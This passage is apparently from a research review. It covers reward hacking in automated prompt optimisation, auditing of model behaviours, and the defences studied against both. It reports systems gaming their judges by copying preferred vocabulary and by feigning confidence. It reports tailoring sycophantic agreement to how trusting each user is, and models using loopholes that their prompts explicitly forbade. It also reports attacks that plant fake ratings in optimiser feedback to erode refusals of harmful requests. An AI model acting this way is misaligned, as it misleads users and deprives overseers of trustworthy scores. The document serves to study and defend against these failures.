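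These results can't provide a success rate. Nobody knows how many strange behaviours the six *WeirdChat* models have in total, so the search may have found most of them or very few. Success can be measured on planted behaviours, because the answer is known, but these may not resemble natural ones. One way to partly address this would be to wait until users discover a natural behaviour in a deployed model, then give the model to auditors who haven't heard about it and count how many find it. Until someone does this on a large scale, the *AuditBench* figures are better for comparing tools than for deciding how much to trust an audit that finds nothing.

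## When prompt search exploits its own scoring rule

The auditors in *AuditBench* were looking for bad behaviour, but an ordinary prompt search can produce it by accident if the scoring rule rewards something nobody wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses the term reward hacking for behaviour that maximises a score while bypassing or damaging the goal behind it. In prompt search, the exploit ends up in the prompt rather than in the model's weights, as it does when training causes the problem.

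### How an exploit gets into a prompt

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system that identified defects and explained its findings. A language model judged the explanations. During optimisation, one edit to the prompt made the system copy the judge's preferred vocabulary. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

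Prompt search can exploit its scoring rule without anyone intending it to. If answers containing certain phrases pass more often, an optimiser model like GEPA's may write an instruction to use those phrases, and the search keeps the new prompt because it scores higher. Held-out questions don't reveal the problem if the same judge marks them, because the phrases raise scores on new questions too. Wahi points out that new questions and a new judge protect against different errors.

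Let $J(p)$ be the average true quality of the outputs under prompt $p$, $\hat{J}(p)$ their average score, and $g(p) = \hat{J}(p) - J(p)$ the average scoring error. The search prefers a new prompt $q$ to $p$ when

$$\hat{J}(q) - \hat{J}(p) = \big[J(q) - J(p)\big] + \big[g(q) - g(p)\big] > 0$$

If the new prompt lowers true quality by 5 points but raises the scoring error by 12, it outscores the old prompt by 7. An error that is the same for every prompt does not change the ranking.

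The damage therefore depends on which outputs the scoring rule overrates. Wahi illustrates this with an invented system that has five possible outputs. Optimisation can shift their probabilities only along one line and by a limited amount. The table shows the results under two flawed scoring rules, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Flaw in the scoring rule | Score before and after | True quality before and after |
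|---|---|---|
| Overrates two rare, poor outputs | 0.30 → 0.79 | 0.31 → 0.60 |
| Overrates a common, worthless output | 0.75 → 0.87 | 0.31 → 0.04 |

Optimisation under the first rule made the best output about three times as common, and the limit stopped it before the poor outputs dominated. Under the second rule, the worthless output's share rose from 50% to 92%. Restricting a search to small changes therefore doesn't protect against a scoring rule that overrates something the model already does often.

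Mild exploits seem to be common in ordinary prompt optimisation. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) optimised 148 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. In one prompt, TextGrad, which revises prompts using written criticism, changed "at least 50" sentences to "exactly 65". This leaves room for the model to miscount and still meet the original requirement. But it also forces every answer to a length that the user never asked for, which the program doesn't penalise.

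A judge model flagged such changes in 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of those from the paper's own method, PrefPO. It also flagged 12.8% of the original, unoptimised prompts, so the absolute rates are probably too high. Singhal and colleagues did not have people check these verdicts. TextGrad's prompts were also nearly 15 times as long as the originals, which gave the judge more text to flag. The exploits brought little benefit. TextGrad's prompts passed all 20 test runs on 84.5% of the tasks and PrefPO's on 82.4%, a difference well within what chance could produce.

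### Three tasks with deliberate flaws

In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll tested whether people could find such exploits by reading the optimised prompt. They built three tasks with known flaws in the scoring rule.

| Environment | Task | What the flawed rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which include a hint that points to a wrong answer | Following the hint when there is one, and otherwise answering correctly |
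| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users with mistaken or speculative ideas | Agreeing with users who trust AI uncritically, but not with sceptical ones |
| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases, then criticise the result | Claiming that every link is sound, because the grader reads the criticism |

In Targeted Sycophancy, the model receives notes on each user's past conversations. These show, for example, whether the user checks advice with a doctor or follows it without question. In Word Chain, a valid chain might run from "rock" to "roll" to "dice", through "rock and roll" and "roll the dice". If the model admits that a link is weak, the grader may reject it, so the scoring rule rewards overconfidence.

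Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA and reinforcement learning on these tasks. For GEPA, they checked whether the optimised system prompt described the exploit. Reinforcement learning leaves no new text to read, so they checked whether the trained model mentioned the exploit in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They compared the two methods at similar rates of exploitation.

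GEPA prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit in "a significant majority of cases". In all three environments, models trained to exploit the rule at similar rates mentioned it less consistently. One prompt for Targeted Sycophancy set out the whole procedure: look through the notes, classify the user as a sceptic or a believer, then tell sceptics that their suspicion is mistaken and believers that it is true. The trained models only sometimes said in their reasoning that they didn't share the user's belief, and they very rarely mentioned that their answer depended on how trusting the user was.

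This comparison somewhat favours prompts. Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks in which a model can exploit the rule without reasoning about it first, so the exploit was unlikely to appear in the chain of thought. They note that exploits in programming tasks usually do appear there, because those exploits take planning. Each of the three flaws can also be described in a sentence or two, while a flaw in a real scoring rule might be harder to describe.

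Two other studies found readable shortcuts in GEPA's prompts, though neither had planted one. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA optimised the system prompt of an agent that works at the command line. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 195 and gained notes on particular test tasks, such as the exact phrases the checking program looks for in the output. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), agents were meant to get information through a designated channel. Some optimised prompts instead contained rules for judging a task from its visible features, so the agents could succeed without the channel. This may be a sensible strategy rather than an exploit, but the channel's designers would want to know about it, and they could find it by reading the prompt.

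### Editing the exploit out

Removing an exploit from a model's weights requires more training, but a person or a language model can remove one from a prompt by deleting the offending instructions. Biddulph and Carroll call this sanitising the prompt, and they used a language model to do it.

After sanitising, the exploitation rate and the score under the flawed rule generally fell, while true performance rose. The prompts had also contained useful advice, such as how to structure an answer, and that advice remained after editing.

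A sanitised prompt may still be too narrow. Biddulph and Carroll give a shortened example from Targeted Sycophancy, where the remaining text instructs the model to reply that there is no scientific evidence, cite psychology and stress, and suggest therapy. That reply suits a test in which the users' ideas are mistaken or speculative, but it would be bad advice for a user whose suspicion was correct.

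Optimised prompts can also help people repair the scoring rule. In Hinted MMLU, a prompt that recommends following hints shows that the data should not contain them. In Word Chain, the remedy would be to hide the model's commentary from the grader. Prompts can reveal harmless parts of a rule too. In Targeted Sycophancy, they often told the model to refer sceptical users to mental health professionals, because the rule gave credit for suggesting that those users talk to a human.

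### Whether a learned strategy has to be readable

The argument for readability is that prompt search doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever it learns must be in the prompt. Because an optimiser model like GEPA's writes ordinary English, a person who reads the whole prompt should find any strategy for exploiting the scoring rule. Deleting the sentences that describe the strategy should then remove it.

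The claim about the weights is correct, but it covers only what the search has changed. If the model was already exploiting the rule, the prompt need not mention it. This happened in an early version of Word Chain, which asked the model to assess its links "with a ruthlessly critical eye". The model often wrote no criticism, even before optimisation. Biddulph and Carroll had to reword the task so that the model started out writing real criticism before they could test whether the search would teach it to stop.

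A model's existing tendency to exploit loopholes can be hard to remove by instruction. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games with deliberate loopholes, and the models sometimes used them even when the prompt explicitly forbade it. A prompt with no trace of an exploit is therefore weak evidence that the model behaves well. To check whether it does, a tester also has to measure the exploitation rate under the starting prompt.

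The claim about ordinary English held up in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, where GEPA never produced a completely unreadable prompt. But a readable prompt doesn't explain how the search arrived at it, and *Reflection in the Dark* (2026) criticises GEPA on these grounds. In the paper's test on school mathematics problems, GEPA started from a defective prompt and accuracy fell from 23.81% to 13.50%. GEPA kept no labelled record of the faults it diagnosed or the reasons for each change, so a reader could see what the final prompt asked for but not why the search had failed.

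The weakest step is the last one, that deleting the description removes the behaviour. In a few cases, the sanitised prompt still caused some exploitation, though less than before. The leftover phrases didn't describe the exploit:

- Some Hinted MMLU questions contained a hint in the form of a fake grading script. A prompt that described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often.
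- In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model confirm users' beliefs with pseudoscience.

Examples can have the same effect, since a prompt can demonstrate an exploit without explaining it.

These leftover phrases are readable, unlike the strings that GCG finds, but their effect isn't obvious from what they ask for. Most readers wouldn't take an instruction about word choice as an instruction to agree with a delusion. In this respect, the phrases resemble the surface-form effects seen earlier.

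They aren't pure cases of surface form, though, because the list of jargon also hints at what the reply should contain. It is hard to work the word "surveillance" into a reply without discussing surveillance. Rewording the prompt would help separate the effects of form and content. If "use serious technical language" had no such effect, the listed words would be responsible, either because of what they suggest or because of the model's associations with them. Replacing them with other surveillance terms would then show whether the topic or the exact words mattered.

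Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could probably spot such phrases because they look odd. That may work for the line about the grading script, but only if the reader knows that some hints look like grading scripts. Style instructions are harder to catch because optimised prompts often contain many harmless ones. Wahi points out more generally that a person can inspect every word of a prompt and still fail to predict what a small change will do.

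The reliable check is to run the edited prompt. Let $H$ be the exploitation rate under the starting, optimised and sanitised prompts. The share of the increase that survives editing is

$$\frac{H_{\text{sanitised}} - H_{\text{start}}}{H_{\text{optimised}} - H_{\text{start}}}$$

With rates of 5%, 60% and 20%, for example, the share is 15/55, or about 27%, so something in the remaining text still encourages the exploit. This calculation requires a way to recognise the exploit. In a real project, the first clue to what to look for may come from the prompt, so it works best to both read the prompt and test it.

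In two of the three environments, no optimised prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to express in words. If so, GEPA's prompts may be readable partly because the method finds only strategies that are easy to describe. Reinforcement learning on the same task could find an exploit that never appears in a prompt, so a prompt with no exploit in it doesn't show that the scoring rule is safe to train on.

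A search can also fail to find a better prompt. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to try to make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions only where a human reply had done so. The search had 1,000 training prompts and 1,000 validation prompts, and could score about 8,000 answers. It never found an instruction that improved on the original, so a reader could learn nothing about the scoring rule from the final prompt.

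Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap between GEPA and reinforcement learning by giving GEPA's optimiser model example answers from a model already trained on the task. The examples helped even without the trained model's chain of thought. Researchers can also use this method to investigate an existing model. The search puts some of what the model learned into words, though whatever the prompt fails to reproduce remains hidden in the weights.

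### Corrupted feedback

The scores themselves can be wrong, through error or tampering, as well as the rule that produces them. Wahi reports an incident in which corrupted labels led an optimiser to delete correct compliance rules from a prompt.

Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, studied deliberate corruption. They ran TextGrad for 50 steps, with GPT-4.1 as both the target model and the optimiser model in most runs. The search started from a one-line prompt and used harmful requests as its training questions. At each step, they measured how often the model complied with 300 other harmful requests. The table gives the rise from the starting compliance rate to the highest rate at any step, in percentage points.

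| Feedback to the optimiser | Change in compliance |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | −2 |
| Correctness score | +18 |
| Harmfulness score, presented as helpfulness | +48 |
| The same, with GPT-5.1 as both models | +24 |
| Helpfulness score, with fake feedback inside the requests | +23 |
| The same, with the defence described below | +7 |

With the helpfulness score, harmful requests alone did not corrupt the prompt, and the optimiser model soon added instructions to refuse them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this score also reflects harmlessness to some extent. The correctness score seems to reflect it less, and with that score compliance rose by 18 points even though nobody had tampered with the scores. A poorly chosen scoring rule can therefore do nearly as much damage as some attacks, at least when all the training requests are harmful.

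The largest rise came from replacing the score with a measure of harm while telling the optimiser model that it was still improving helpfulness. More generally, *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) finds that ordinary optimisers given a harmful objective weaken a model's safeguards.

An attacker can fake feedback without access to the real scores by putting text that looks like a rating into the requests. The optimiser model may then treat this text as real feedback. Compliance rose by 10 points even when only 10% of the training requests came from the harmful set and the rest were mostly ordinary.

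The defence, called highlighting, marks where each request begins and ends so that the optimiser model can tell a user's text from real feedback. It cut the rise in compliance from 23 points to 7 and lowered the peak rate from 30% to 15%. The average helpfulness score was as high as in the run without an attack. Highlighting changes the layout, but it is not purely a change of surface form, because the markers also indicate which text the optimiser model should trust.

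Highlighting reduced the problem but didn't remove it, since compliance fell by 2 points when there was no attack. With 300 test requests, a 15-point difference between the peak rates is too large to come from the choice of requests. But Zhao and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the size of the benefit could be quite different in another run.

The defence also does nothing if the real scores are corrupt. For that case, Zhao and colleagues suggest using several independent scores and investigating when they disagree. Wahi describes another check, which is to include a test question whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A system that gives this answer has probably gained access to the answer key, or something else has gone wrong with the scoring.

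Reading the prompt would also help here. The excerpts Zhao and colleagues print from their most harmful prompts contain explicit instructions to ignore safety rules or minimise refusals. A company that optimises prompts automatically on private customer data may be unable to inspect the requests, but it can still read the resulting prompt before using it.
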